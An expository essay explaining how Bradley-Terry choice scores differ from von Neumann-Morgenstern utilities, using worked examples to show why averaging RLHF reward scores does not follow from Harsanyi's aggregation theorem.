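# Bradley-Terry choice scores and von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities: why they differ and what this means for aggregating preferences

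## Two scales that are both called utility

A Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of choices between pairs of options. It assigns each option a number, and the difference between two numbers determines the probability that a person picks one option over the other. A von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utility function also assigns numbers to options, but these come from a person's preferences among gambles. They measure how large a risk of a bad outcome the person would accept for a chance of a good one. Economists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers use the word "utility" for both kinds of number. This is harmless unless someone applies a result about one kind to the other, as some researchers who work on training AI language models have done. They fit Bradley-Terry scores to people's choices, average the scores across people, and justify the average with a theorem about vNM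 utilities.

### Scores from pairwise choices

People who face the same choice twice do not always choose the same way. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites earlier evidence that people's choices between risky options are about 75–85% consistent on average. To make use of this inconsistency, a Bradley-Terry model gives each option a positive strength and assumes that a rater (the person or AI model making the choices) picks x over y with a probability equal to x's share of the two options' combined strength. An option of strength 3 is then chosen over an option of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used the same formula for chess tournaments in the 1920s.

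Practitioners commonly work with the logarithm of the strength, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. Call this logarithm the option's choice score, s(x). The formula becomes

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(x) − s(y))))

which is an S-shaped curve, the logistic function, applied to the difference between the two scores. Options with equal scores each win half the time. A difference of 0.5 gives the higher option 62% of the choices, a difference of 1 gives it 73%, a difference of 2 gives it 88%, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. The arithmetic also runs backwards. A rater who picks x over y 73% of the time does so at odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the scores differ by 1. At 88% the odds are about 7.4 to 1, and the difference is 2.

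Because score differences add, the model's predictions can be wrong. Suppose a rater compares three outcomes, W (the worst), M (the middle one) and B (the best). If the rater picks M over W 73% of the time and B over M 73% of the time, then B's score is 2 above W's, and the rater should pick B over W 88% of the time. When real choices depart from this pattern, no set of scores reproduces them exactly. The usual fitting procedure, maximum likelihood, then finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

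Choice frequencies determine the unit of the scale but not its zero. Adding 10 to every score changes no difference between scores and therefore no probability, but doubling every score would turn a 73% preference into an 88% one. For every rater, a difference of one unit means choosing the higher option 73% of the time. It doesn't necessarily mean the same difference in liking, because a rater whose choices are noisier ends up with smaller score differences between the same options. The amount of noise is usually called the temperature.

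### Utilities from gambles

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern built their scale from a person's preferences among lotteries. The full proof is in the 1947 edition. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a stated probability for each, such as a 70% chance of B and a 30% chance of W. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with a single prize. These probabilities are part of what the person is offered, whereas the probabilities in a Bradley-Terry model describe how often the rater picks each option. The theory treats the person's preference between two lotteries as settled.

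Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns people whose preferences satisfy four conditions, the vNM axioms. With K, L and N standing for any lotteries:

- Completeness: the person prefers K to L, prefers L to K, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if K is at least as good as L, and L is at least as good as N, then K is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if K is better than L and L is better than N, some chance of K, with N otherwise, is exactly as good as L.
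- Independence: if K is at least as good as L, it stays so when the same chance of N replaces part of each, and the converse holds too.

A person satisfies all four exactly when there is a function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u. The expected value is the sum of the outcomes' numbers, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had practically defined utility as the quantity whose expected value one may legitimately calculate. The theorem doesn't require u to measure pleasure or how intensely someone wants a thing.

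The standard gamble measures von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. An interviewer offers a person a choice between M for certain and a gamble that yields B with probability p and W otherwise. The person takes the gamble when p is 1, because it is then certain to yield B, and keeps M when p is 0, because the gamble is then certain to yield W. By the continuity axiom, there is a value of p in between at which the person is indifferent. If we set u(W) = 0 and u(B) = 1, the gamble's expected utility at that point is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so u(M) = p. For example, someone who would give up M only for at least an 80% chance of B has a utility of 0.8 for M.

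The independence axiom allows these numbers to rank lotteries of every kind, because it lets the interviewer replace M in any lottery with the gamble that the person finds equally good. For the person just described, a coin toss between M and B is as good as a 90% chance of B and a 10% chance of W, since half of 80% plus half of 100% is 90%. Every lottery over the three outcomes can be reduced in this way to a single chance of B against W, and the person prefers the lottery with the larger chance of B.

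Assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best is a convention. Chen and Liu use it too, and point out that this normalisation does not change the ranking of any two alternatives. Any other two numbers would work, provided the best outcome gets the larger one. A vNM utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying all the utilities by the same positive constant and adding the same constant to each gives a function that represents the same preferences.

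Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way. A Fahrenheit reading is 1.8 times the Celsius reading plus 32, so 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. It makes no sense to call 20 degrees Celsius twice as hot as 10, because the same two readings in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. But the step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and this is also true in Fahrenheit, where the steps are 36 and 18 degrees. The conversion preserves ratios of intervals. Similarly, whether M lies halfway or four-fifths of the way from W to B on a person's vNM utility scale is a fact about that person, and it doesn't depend on the choice of zero or unit.

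Each person's zero and unit can be chosen separately, so the vNM axioms alone give no meaning to the claim that moving from W to B is a larger gain for one person than for another.

### Ana, Ben and Cleo

Suppose three people all rank B over M and M over W. Each has settled preferences among lotteries that satisfy all four axioms, but sometimes makes a mistake when choosing between two sure outcomes. The table gives their choice scores, the corresponding choice frequencies, and the vNM utilities that standard gambles would produce.

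| Rater | Choice scores of W, M, B | M over W | B over M | B over W | vNM utilities of W, M, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0, 1, 2 | 73% | 73% | 88% | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Ben | 0, 1, 2 | 73% | 73% | 88% | 0, 0.8, 1 |
| Cleo | 0, 0.5, 1 | 62% | 62% | 73% | 0, 0.5, 1 |

Ana's scores are her vNM utilities multiplied by two, which is a positive affine transformation. An analyst who mistook the scores for vNM utilities would therefore still predict all her preferences among lotteries correctly.

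The analyst would mispredict some of Ben's choices between gambles. Ben chooses between sure outcomes in exactly the same proportions as Ana, so his scores are the same as hers, with M halfway between W and B. But his choices between gambles give M a utility four-fifths of the way from W to B. Rescaling can't remove the disagreement, because matching his scores of 0 and 2 for W and B to his utilities of 0 and 1 means halving every score, which gives M 0.5 instead of 0.8. Suppose Ben can have either M for certain or a lottery with a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of W. The lottery's expected score is 1.2, against 1 for M, so the analyst expects him to gamble. But its expected utility is 0.6, against 0.8 for M, so Ben chooses M. The analyst would make the same mistake for any chance of B between 50% and 80%. The two scales have a shape mismatch, meaning that they space one person's outcomes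 differently, so neither is a positive affine transformation of the other.

Ben's vNM utility of 0.8 for M could mean that he likes M nearly as much as B, or that he likes it only moderately and dislikes risk. We don't need to know which is true to predict his choices between gambles.

Cleo's choice scores have the right shape. M is halfway between W and B, as it is on her vNM scale, so the scores can be used to predict her preferences among lotteries. The problem arises when her scores are compared with Ana's. The two women have the same vNM utilities, but the intervals between Cleo's scores are half as long because she chooses less consistently. She picks B over M 62% of the time, while Ana does so 73% of the time. Suppose that one of them can have B and the other must take W. If each person's vNM utilities run from 0 to 1, the total is 1 either way. Their choice scores total 2 if Ana gets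 B and 1 if Cleo does, so a planner who adds up scores will favour Ana solely because she makes fewer slips. This is a unit mismatch, in which each person's temperature stretches or shrinks their scale without changing its shape.

The tie was an artefact as well, since running every person's scale from 0 to 1 is a convention. vNM theory therefore cannot supply the "true" exchange rate between Ana and Cleo. But a planner who adds up choice scores also adopts an exchange rate, one set by how consistently each person chooses, and still needs a reason for it.

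A related problem arises when evaluators of computer-generated text ask annotators for ratings instead of choices. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out that giving all annotators the same rating scale does not make their utilities suitable for averaging, because they may use it with different magnitudes. An annotator who spreads ratings more widely has more influence on the average. Standardising each annotator's ratings does not necessarily solve the problem either.

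The two mismatches need different corrections. Doubling Cleo's scores would make them match Ana's, but multiplying Ben's scores by any number would still leave M in the wrong place. A rater with Cleo's scores and Ben's utilities would have both mismatches.

### Where the confusion arises

Economists were already worried about a version of this confusion in the 1950s. *Expected utility* (2002), a text on the economist John Quiggin's website, reports that the statistician Leonard Savage warned in 1954 against confusing vNM utility with the older idea of utility in situations without risk. Kenneth Arrow had gone further in 1951 and called cardinal utility under certainty, a scale whose spacing would mean something even without gambles, "a meaningless concept". The spacing of Bradley-Terry scores does mean something without gambles, because it measures how reliably people choose one option over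 another. But it does not follow that the same spacing governs how people gamble or how much they stand to gain.

The spacing matters so much because of a theorem in welfare economics. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) assumed that society's preferences among lotteries, like those of its members, satisfy the vNM axioms. He showed that if society is also indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, its utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' vNM utilities.

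In AI the scores come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. Annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers then train a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score, to fit these choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. They adjust the language model to produce responses that score highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that people usually read this fitting as a statistical estimate of "latent utilities", which hides the fact that annotators may simply disagree. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes a similar standard interpretation, in which a randomly drawn annotator's chance of choosing a response depends on the response's "utility value".

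Researchers use the same vocabulary when the rater is a language model. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fits a Thurstonian model, a close relative of Bradley-Terry with bell-curve noise, to pairwise choices and treats the mean of each fitted distribution as the outcome's utility. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) converts a model's logits, the raw numbers from which it computes the probability of each next word, into "systematic utilities", and shortly afterward cites von Neumann and Morgenstern on positive affine transformations. Calling these quantities utilities is ordinary usage in the economics of choice, where "random utility" has long meant an underlying value plus noise, and it causes problems only when an argument requires vNM utilities.

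One recent argument does depend on it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, assume that each user chooses between responses according to a Bradley-Terry model, and aim to estimate how the average of the users' utilities ranks the responses. They call this average "a canonical measure of social welfare" and cite Harsanyi's theorem in support. Their summary of the theorem includes the premise that each user has vNM utilities over uncertain prospects, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the utilities in their model are over outcomes without risk. So they saw at least the part of the gap that concerns Ben. The part that concerns Cleo comes from their assumption that noise is the same size for every user. If real users differ in how much they waver, that difference appears in the model as a difference in the size of their utilities. Their statistical results still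 hold for averages of choice scores, whatever those averages mean, but Harsanyi's theorem doesn't support calling the average social welfare.

Lambert is more cautious. He writes that in theory the vNM theorem gives designers "license" to build scalar functions of preference, but then lists reasons to doubt that its assumptions hold for human annotators. Their preferences drift over time, the visual layout of the options affects what they choose, and their measured preferences may not be transitive. Ana, Ben and Cleo satisfy all the theorem's assumptions, yet adding up their choice scores would still give the wrong result.

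## What Bradley-Terry scores measure

The Bradley-Terry formula fits scores to a rater's choices without explaining why the choices vary. Economists usually explain the variation with a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed value to the rater, plus a random error that changes with each choice. In this model, a choice score is the option's value divided by the size of the rater's errors, and pairwise choices reveal only this ratio. A wide gap between two scores may therefore mean that the rater cares a lot about the difference between the options, or merely that the difference is easy to see.

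### Value plus noise

Suppose option x has value v(x) to a rater. Each time the rater considers x, it seems to be worth U(x) = v(x) + ε, where ε is a new random error, and the rater picks whichever option seems to be worth more. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the errors are independent and each has a Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell curve. The chance that an error is smaller than t is then exp(−exp(−t/τ)), where τ is the rater's temperature and sets the spread of the errors.

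To find the probability that x seems better than y, let T(x) = exp(−U(x)/τ). A larger U gives a smaller T, so the rater picks the option with the smaller T. When the errors are Gumbel, T(x) behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens at an average rate of exp(v(x)/τ), such as the next click of a Geiger counter. Choosing between x and y is then like waiting to see which of two counters clicks first. A counter that clicks three times as fast as the other comes first 75% of the time, and in general each counter's chance is its share of the combined rate:

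P(x over y) = exp(v(x)/τ) / (exp(v(x)/τ) + exp(v(y)/τ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(x) − v(y))/τ))

The rates are the "strengths" of the Bradley-Terry model, and the choice score s(x) is v(x)/τ plus a constant that is the same for every option. Normally distributed errors give very similar probabilities, so the exact shape of the Gumbel distribution matters little. The assumptions that the error is added to a fixed value and has the same distribution for every option matter much more.

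*On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility* (Batley, 2007) gives an example without that assumption. A person chooses among three options on five occasions. Two options have constant utilities of 2 and 3, while the third option's utility is sometimes 1 and sometimes 4. The person picks the third option on the two occasions when its utility is 4, and otherwise picks the option with a utility of 3. Squaring all the utilities changes their spacing but none of the choices. The spacing matters only when the economist assumes that each option's utility is a fixed value plus an error, and that the error has the same distribution for every option. Even then, Batley points out, multiplying all the values and errors by the same positive number doesn't change any choice probability.

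Suppose Ana and Cleo have the same underlying values, 0 for W, 0.5 for M and 1 for B, but Ana's temperature is 0.5 and Cleo's is 1. Dividing the values by the temperatures gives their earlier choice scores. Cleo's scores are half of Ana's because her temperature is twice as high, but their preferences are the same. If Cleo's temperature kept rising, her scores would shrink towards zero and her choices would become more like coin tosses, though she would still want B just as much.

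Another explanation fits Cleo's choices equally well. She might be exactly as careful as Ana but have half as much to gain.

| Rater | Values of W, M, B | Temperature | Choice scores | B over W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 2 | 88% |
| Cleo, if she is noisier | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 73% |
| Cleo, if she has less at stake | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 73% |

Even if Cleo repeated the three comparisons a million times, we couldn't tell which explanation is right, because both give the same probability for every pair.

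Formulas for reward models usually omit the temperature τ. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), for example, the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards, which isn't divided by τ. Omitting τ is equivalent to setting it to 1, so the noise remains and its scale becomes the unit of reward.

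### Comparing raters

Researchers sometimes give each rater a separate parameter, β, which is 1 divided by the rater's temperature. They often call it a rationality parameter, because a rater with a high β rarely picks the worse option. If σ stands for the logistic function, rater i picks x over y with probability

σ(β_i (r(x) − r(y)))

where r is a single set of values that all the raters share. In this model we can compare the raters' noise. The log-odds of a rater's choice, which is the gap between his or her two choice scores, equals β_i (r(x) − r(y)). Dividing Ana's log-odds by Cleo's for the same pair cancels r and leaves the ratio of their β's. For B against W this is 2 divided by 1, and for M against W it is 1 divided by 0.5, so Ana's β is twice Cleo's. One constant is still free, since doubling every β and halving r changes nothing, but we can fix it by setting Ana's β to 1.

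Now suppose that each rater has their own values, r_i. The log-odds become β_i (r_i(x) − r_i(y)), and the ratio between Ana and Cleo reflects both how much noisier Cleo is and how much less she has at stake. For any rater, we can multiply β_i by 10 and divide all of r_i by 10 without changing any probability. We can do this separately for each rater, so a data set with a thousand raters leaves a thousand constants undetermined. More comparisons give a better estimate of each rater's product of β_i and r_i, but they cannot separate the two factors.

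Checking whether the raters share r cannot establish that their stakes are equal. If Ana's log-odds were twice Cleo's on one pair and four times Cleo's on another, we could conclude that they do not share a single set of values. But the ratio is the same on every pair, which shows only that their values are proportional. Cleo's values may equal Ana's or be half as large. A researcher who estimates β_i has already assumed that the stakes are equal, so the estimate is not evidence that they are.

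The assumption is reasonable for some tasks, such as judging which of two answers contains an arithmetic mistake. There, r describes the answers, and a low β suggests that the annotator isn't good at arithmetic. The assumption is much less reasonable when r is meant to measure how much each person would gain from an outcome, because a planner who adds up utilities needs to find out those gains.

### From sensations to Debreu's theorem

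Psychologists used this kind of measurement before economists did. In the nineteenth century Gustav Fechner built scales of sensation from how well people could tell apart stimuli such as two weights. In 1927 Louis Thurstone extended the method to qualities that have no physical measure, such as the seriousness of crimes. He assumed that the impression each item makes varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, and he placed items on a scale according to how often people judged one above another. Bradley and Terry's 1952 model uses a logistic curve instead of a bell curve. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the same formula from the axiom that the odds of choosing x rather than y do not depend on which other options are available. This axiom implies that each option has a strength, unique up to multiplication by a positive constant.

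The economist Jacob Marschak brought these ideas into economics around 1960 as a theory of one person who faces the same choice repeatedly. According to Batley, in 1968 Daniel McFadden turned it into a theory of many people choosing, which better suited the data economists had. The error term could then include differences between people, so some of the variation that looks like noise in a population may be lasting disagreement between people who each choose consistently.

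Gérard Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, from 1958, contains the most general result in this tradition. It does not assume a logistic curve, a bell curve or any other particular shape. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, restate the theorem. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a person picks a over b when forced to choose. Assume that P(a, b) and P(b, a) add up to 1, and that neither is ever exactly 0 or 1. Debreu's conditions are:

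- Richness: if the person picks b over a with a probability of at least q, and c over a with a probability of at most q, there is some option d that the person picks over a with a probability of exactly q.
- The quadruple condition: if P(a, b) is at least as large as P(c, d), then P(a, c) is at least as large as P(b, d).
- Continuity: P(x, z) depends continuously on P(x, y) and P(y, z).

When all of these hold, there is a function u, unique up to a positive affine transformation, such that P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). A person's choice probabilities are therefore enough to establish that the step from W to M is as large as the step from M to B.

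The quadruple condition is the main requirement for choice probabilities to follow differences in u. Whenever u(a) − u(b) is at least u(c) − u(d), adding u(b) − u(c) to both sides shows that u(a) − u(c) is at least u(b) − u(d). The condition therefore requires that if the probability of choosing a over b is at least that of choosing c over d, then the probability of choosing a over c is at least that of choosing b over d.

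None of the conditions involves lotteries. Davidson and Marschak allow the options to include wagers, but their general theory doesn't require this, and every option could be a sure outcome. So the theorem gives a scale with the same kind of uniqueness as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but derives it from choice probabilities instead of preferences between lotteries. It leaves the unit free because it uses only the order of the probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model fixes the unit by adding a specific curve, on which a gap of 1 always means a 73% chance of choosing the higher-scored option.

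Baccelli and Mongin (2016) point out in *Choice-based cardinal utility* that a scale of this sort is unique only among scales that represent the data by differences. Taking exponentials of the scores gives Bradley-Terry strengths, which represent the same data by ratios. Ana's scores of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to strengths of 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so M is halfway from W to B in the scores but only 27% of the way in the strengths. Both scales describe her choices perfectly, so saying that M is halfway between W and B for Ana assumes a representation by differences that her choices do not require.

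### Are reliable choices strong preferences?

A wide gap between two scores means that the rater picks one option over the other more consistently, not necessarily that the rater wants it much more. Davidson and Marschak quote an old adage from psychophysics that "equally often noticed differences are equal", with the exception "unless noticed always or never". They illustrate the exception with money. A person always picks 6 cents over 5 cents, and always picks thousands of dollars over nothing. If equal probabilities meant equal differences in utility, the extra cent would be worth as much as the thousands of dollars, which they call "intuitively absurd".

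They suggest ignoring comparisons that always go the same way, though they had not worked out how to change the axioms to allow for this. A Bradley-Terry model can't assign such comparisons a finite score gap, because any finite gap predicts that the worse option will sometimes be chosen. But excluding these comparisons doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a rater picks 6 cents over 5 cents 99% of the time, slipping only when distracted. The gap between the scores is then 4.6. Suppose the same rater is asked on many different days whether she would rather be a doctor or a lawyer, and picks doctor 55% of the time. That gap is 0.2. If the gaps measured strength of preference, the extra cent would matter to her 23 times as much as becoming a doctor instead of a lawyer.

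A defender of the scores could reply that the two careers may be almost equally good for her, even though choosing a career is important. This is sometimes true, and if it is true here, a modest improvement to one career, such as a better salary, should lead her to choose it.

Improving one option may not settle a close choice, as Leonard Savage showed with an example in a letter to Luce, which Baccelli and Mongin discuss. A boy slightly prefers a pony to an ordinary bicycle, and slightly prefers a better bicycle to the pony, but can hardly decide in either case. Yet he takes the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. Suppose that each slight preference means choosing the preferred option 52% of the time, which is a score gap of 0.08. Score gaps add up, so the better bicycle's score is 0.16 above the ordinary one's. The model therefore predicts that he will pick the better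 bicycle over the ordinary one 54% of the time, but he always picks it.

The boy hesitates over the pony because he finds ponies and bicycles hard to compare, so his hesitation doesn't show that he values them nearly equally. Two bicycles differ in only a few respects, and he can see at once which is better in those. In random utility terms, his temperature is high when he compares a pony with a bicycle and low when he compares two bicycles, but a Bradley-Terry model has only one temperature for all his comparisons.

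Besides similarity, a rater's attention and expertise and the wording of the options can plausibly change the rater's temperature without changing what he or she has at stake. An annotator will make more slips at the end of a long shift than at the beginning. A doctor will usually spot the more dangerous of two medical answers, while a layperson may be guessing. In *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) expect choices to be noisier when a payoff is presented as a sum of several positive and negative numbers than when the same payoff is presented as a single amount.

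Baccelli and Mongin object more generally that theorems like Debreu's cannot establish that the resulting utility differences represent strengths of preference, because the axioms concern only how often a person chooses one thing over another. They find it especially strange to credit people with a settled ranking of the differences between options when economists developed these models for people who lack a settled ranking of the options themselves, or who have one and make mistakes in following it.

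The second part of this objection seems weaker than the first. Cleo has definite preferences and an unsteady hand, and she could still want B much more than M. But the first part holds, because to infer how much she wants B from her choice frequencies, we need a claim about how her errors work that the frequencies don't provide.

### Asking annotators what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, apply this criticism to language models. They compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake in a chatbot's answer to replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Annotators would prefer the improved answer almost every time in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry model would give the two improvements about the same importance. They also point out that training data usually contain only one comparison of each pair of responses, so developers can't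 observe how often annotators would choose one response over the other.

They also prove that no training method that uses only the direction of each preference can always find the best model. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each is better on one of them. Two developers may agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their data are identical, so any such method must recommend the same model to both, and one developer will get the model they like less. However, the proof treats each preference as certain. Repeated noisy choices carry more information, and the theorem doesn't show that this extra information is useless. The spelling example is a better argument against using it to measure importance.

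To measure importance directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet had proposed a similar idea in 1955, as Baccelli and Mongin recount: comparing utility differences by what a person would pay for each exchange. Five annotators, some undergraduates and others experienced freelancers, gave over 25,000 judgements on responses from two existing collections of chatbot conversations. The payments were hypothetical, and some judgements were made relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. The annotators reported that stating an amount took about 6–10% longer than picking a response.

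Whitfill and Slocum then trained one language model on the choices and another on the amounts. They trained the first with direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula without building a separate reward model. For pairs held back from training, they compared the reward differences implied by each model with the amounts annotators had said they would pay. The mean squared error was 55.92% smaller for the model trained on amounts.

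This is weaker evidence against Bradley-Terry scores than it looks, because the second model was trained to predict the kind of number it was tested on. The first model was trained on only one choice per pair, so it may have failed because it had too little data, not because choice frequencies are uninformative about importance. The amounts are also a rough standard. When Whitfill and Slocum had annotators judge the same small set of items, the annotators agreed about 67% of the time.

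They also argue that the Bradley-Terry model implies a logistic distribution of the amounts, and find that the actual distribution is more sharply peaked and has thinner tails. But the model only makes the errors logistic around the true difference for a single pair. It does not restrict how the true differences are spread across thousands of different pairs, which is mostly what their histogram shows.

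A third test is more persuasive because it uses a separate judgement as the standard. Whitfill and Slocum constructed pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for an annotator to say which model he or she preferred overall. The method that used stated amounts ranked the annotator's preferred model higher in 90.27% of 401 cases, against 83.29% for the method that used only choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 91.67% and 33.33%. So counting which model wins more prompts often gives the right answer, but when it conflicts with the stated amounts, the amounts are usually more accurate. The result still needs some caution because the researchers piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that had given promising results.

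The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained chatbots on the full data. On held-out pairs, training on choices and training on amounts produced the preferred response about equally often, 51.1% and 51.6% of the time. When the researchers weighted each pair by what the annotator would pay, the figures were 52.8% and 56.7%. Training on choices did better on differences of style, by 66.7% to 55.6%, so annotators can evidently have consistent preferences about things they don't consider worth much.

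### When scores do follow strength

Chambers and colleagues study a related theoretical question, whether noisy choices are a sign that someone understands a decision poorly. The person in their model doesn't know exactly what two options are worth, receives imperfect information, and picks the option with the higher expected utility. They compare how random the person's choices are, how confident the person is of having picked the better option, and how well the person understands the decision, which they define as the utility the person can expect from it. In general these are unrelated. One source of information may make the person's choices less random and the person more confident than another source would, but still leave the person with lower expected utility.

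This is possible because randomness and confidence concern only which option is better, while understanding also depends on how much better it is. Suppose two annotators each judge 100 pairs of answers. In 90 pairs, the answers differ by a spelling mistake, and choosing the better one is worth 1 unit. In the other 10, they differ by a medical error, and choosing the better one is worth 100. The first annotator always catches the spelling mistakes but guesses about medicine, so she gets about 95 pairs right and gains about 590 units. The second catches 80% of the spelling mistakes and every medical error, so he gets about 82 right and gains 1,072. His choices are noisier but do nearly twice as much good. The first annotator's choice scores would also put a huge gap between answers that differ in spelling and none between answers that differ in medical safety.

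The same results help explain why the method worked well in psychophysics. In many of those experiments, participants earn a reward for each correct answer, regardless of the size of the difference they detect. Chambers and colleagues show that confidence and understanding coincide when participants are rewarded only for being correct. They warn against applying conclusions from such tasks to economic choices, where mistakes can have small or large consequences.

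They also identify conditions under which less random choices do go with better understanding, and some standard models of noisy choice, including the logit model that underlies Bradley-Terry, can satisfy them. This allows a limited defence of choice scores. If all of a rater's comparisons are equally easy, so that the same τ applies to each, then the scores track strength of preference within that set of comparisons, and a score gap twice as wide corresponds to a difference in value twice as large.

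It is hard to know when comparisons are equally easy. Savage's boy fails an obvious check because his score gaps don't add up, but a rater can pass that check and still have misleading scores. Suppose a donor compares projects that would cure 10, 20 and 40 people. People often judge quantities by their ratios, so she may tell 40 from 20 as reliably as 20 from 10. If she picks the larger project 73% of the time in both cases, and picks 40 over 10 88% of the time, a Bradley-Terry model fits her choices perfectly with scores of 0, 1 and 2. Yet if every cure matters equally to her, going from 20 cures to 40 is worth twice as much as going from 10 to 20. Her choices are consistent with comparisons being equally easy on a logarithmic scale, which isn't the scale on which she values cures.

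The defence is most plausible when one person compares options that differ in the same few ways, such as ten drafts of the same summary, and least plausible when the scores cover many subjects, where the annotator may be checking spelling in one comparison and drug doses in the next.

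## Why choices between sure outcomes do not reveal vNM utilities

Even if all of a rater's comparisons were equally easy, so that the choice scores measured strength of preference as well as they could, we could not infer from the scores how the rater chooses between gambles. Any set of scores is compatible with any attitude to risk that respects the ranking of the outcomes.

### One set of scores, any attitude to risk

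Let s be any choice scores and φ any continuous, strictly increasing function, and suppose the chooser's vNM utility for each outcome x is φ(s(x)). The expected utility of a lottery L, written EU(L), lies between the utilities of its worst and best prizes, so exactly one score t satisfies φ(t) = EU(L). A sure outcome with this score would be exactly as good as the lottery, so we can call t = φ⁻¹(EU(L)) the lottery's equivalent score.

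Now suppose that the person compares lotteries by their equivalent scores, with the usual logistic noise. If σ again stands for the logistic function, the probability of choosing lottery L over lottery K is

P(L over K) = σ(φ⁻¹(EU(L)) − φ⁻¹(EU(K)))

When the options are two sure outcomes, x and y, their expected utilities are φ(s(x)) and φ(s(y)). Applying φ⁻¹ gives s(x) and s(y), so the person picks x over y with probability σ(s(x) − s(y)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the original scores, and it does not depend on φ.

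When the options are lotteries, φ affects the choices. Since φ⁻¹ is also increasing, the person picks L more often than K exactly when L has the higher expected utility. If we treat the more frequent choice as the person's settled preference, these preferences rank lotteries by the expected value of φ(s) and so satisfy all four vNM axioms.

Every increasing φ therefore produces the same choices between sure outcomes, so we cannot tell from those choices which φ is right. We can learn the order of a person's vNM utilities from them, but not the spacing.

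Ana and Ben both have choice scores of 0, 1 and 2 for W, M and B. Ana's φ is the straight line φ(t) = t/2, which gives her utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. Ben's utilities are 0, 0.8 and 1, and one φ that gives them is φ(t) = (16/15)(1 − 4^(−t)). A third person, Dora, has the same scores but enjoys risk. Her φ is (4^t − 1)/15, so her utility for M is only 0.2.

Suppose Ben must choose between M and a coin toss that yields B or W. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5, and solving φ(t) = 0.5 gives an equivalent score of about 0.46. This is 0.54 below M's score of 1, so Ben takes the toss 37% of the time. For Ana, the toss has an equivalent score of 1, the same as M's, so she takes it half the time. The table shows how often each person takes a gamble between B and W instead of keeping M.

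| Chance of B in the gamble | Ana | Ben | Dora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 37% | 63% |
| 60% | 55% | 40% | 66% |
| 80% | 65% | 50% | 70% |

Ana is indifferent between M and the gamble when the chance of B is 50%, Ben when it is 80%, and Dora when it is 20%. Yet all three choose between sure outcomes in the same proportions. A more sharply bent curve would describe someone who demands a 99% chance of B before giving up M but still chooses between sure outcomes in those proportions. Debreu's theorem cannot be used to distinguish these people either, because its scale is built from the same choice frequencies.

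vNM utilities don't determine choice scores either. Suppose standard gambles show that someone's vNM utilities for W, M and B are 0, 0.8 and 1. The person's choice scores could be 0, 1 and 2, like Ben's, but they could also be 0, 1.6 and 2, or 0, 0.1 and 5. For each set of scores, there is an increasing curve that turns it into the same utilities.

Ben and Dora choose in a fairly natural way. They treat each lottery like the sure outcome they find equally good, and make mistakes about as often as they would between two such outcomes. They also fit the random utility model, since each lottery has a fixed value plus a random error. One could rule them out by assuming that the errors act on differences in expected utility instead, but choices between sure outcomes can't test this assumption, because it is compatible with any set of scores.

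### What a curved utility function contains

Ben's φ flattens as the score rises, so going from M to B adds less to his vNM utility than going from W to M. Economists call a person with a curve like this risk-averse. People can be risk-averse for two quite different reasons.

Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, begin with a choice between 500,000 francs for certain and an even chance of 1,500,000 francs or nothing. The gamble is worth 750,000 francs on average, but they would take the sure money and expect that many rational people would too. This may be because getting 1,500,000 francs doesn't feel three times as good as getting 500,000, or because people dislike the risk itself.

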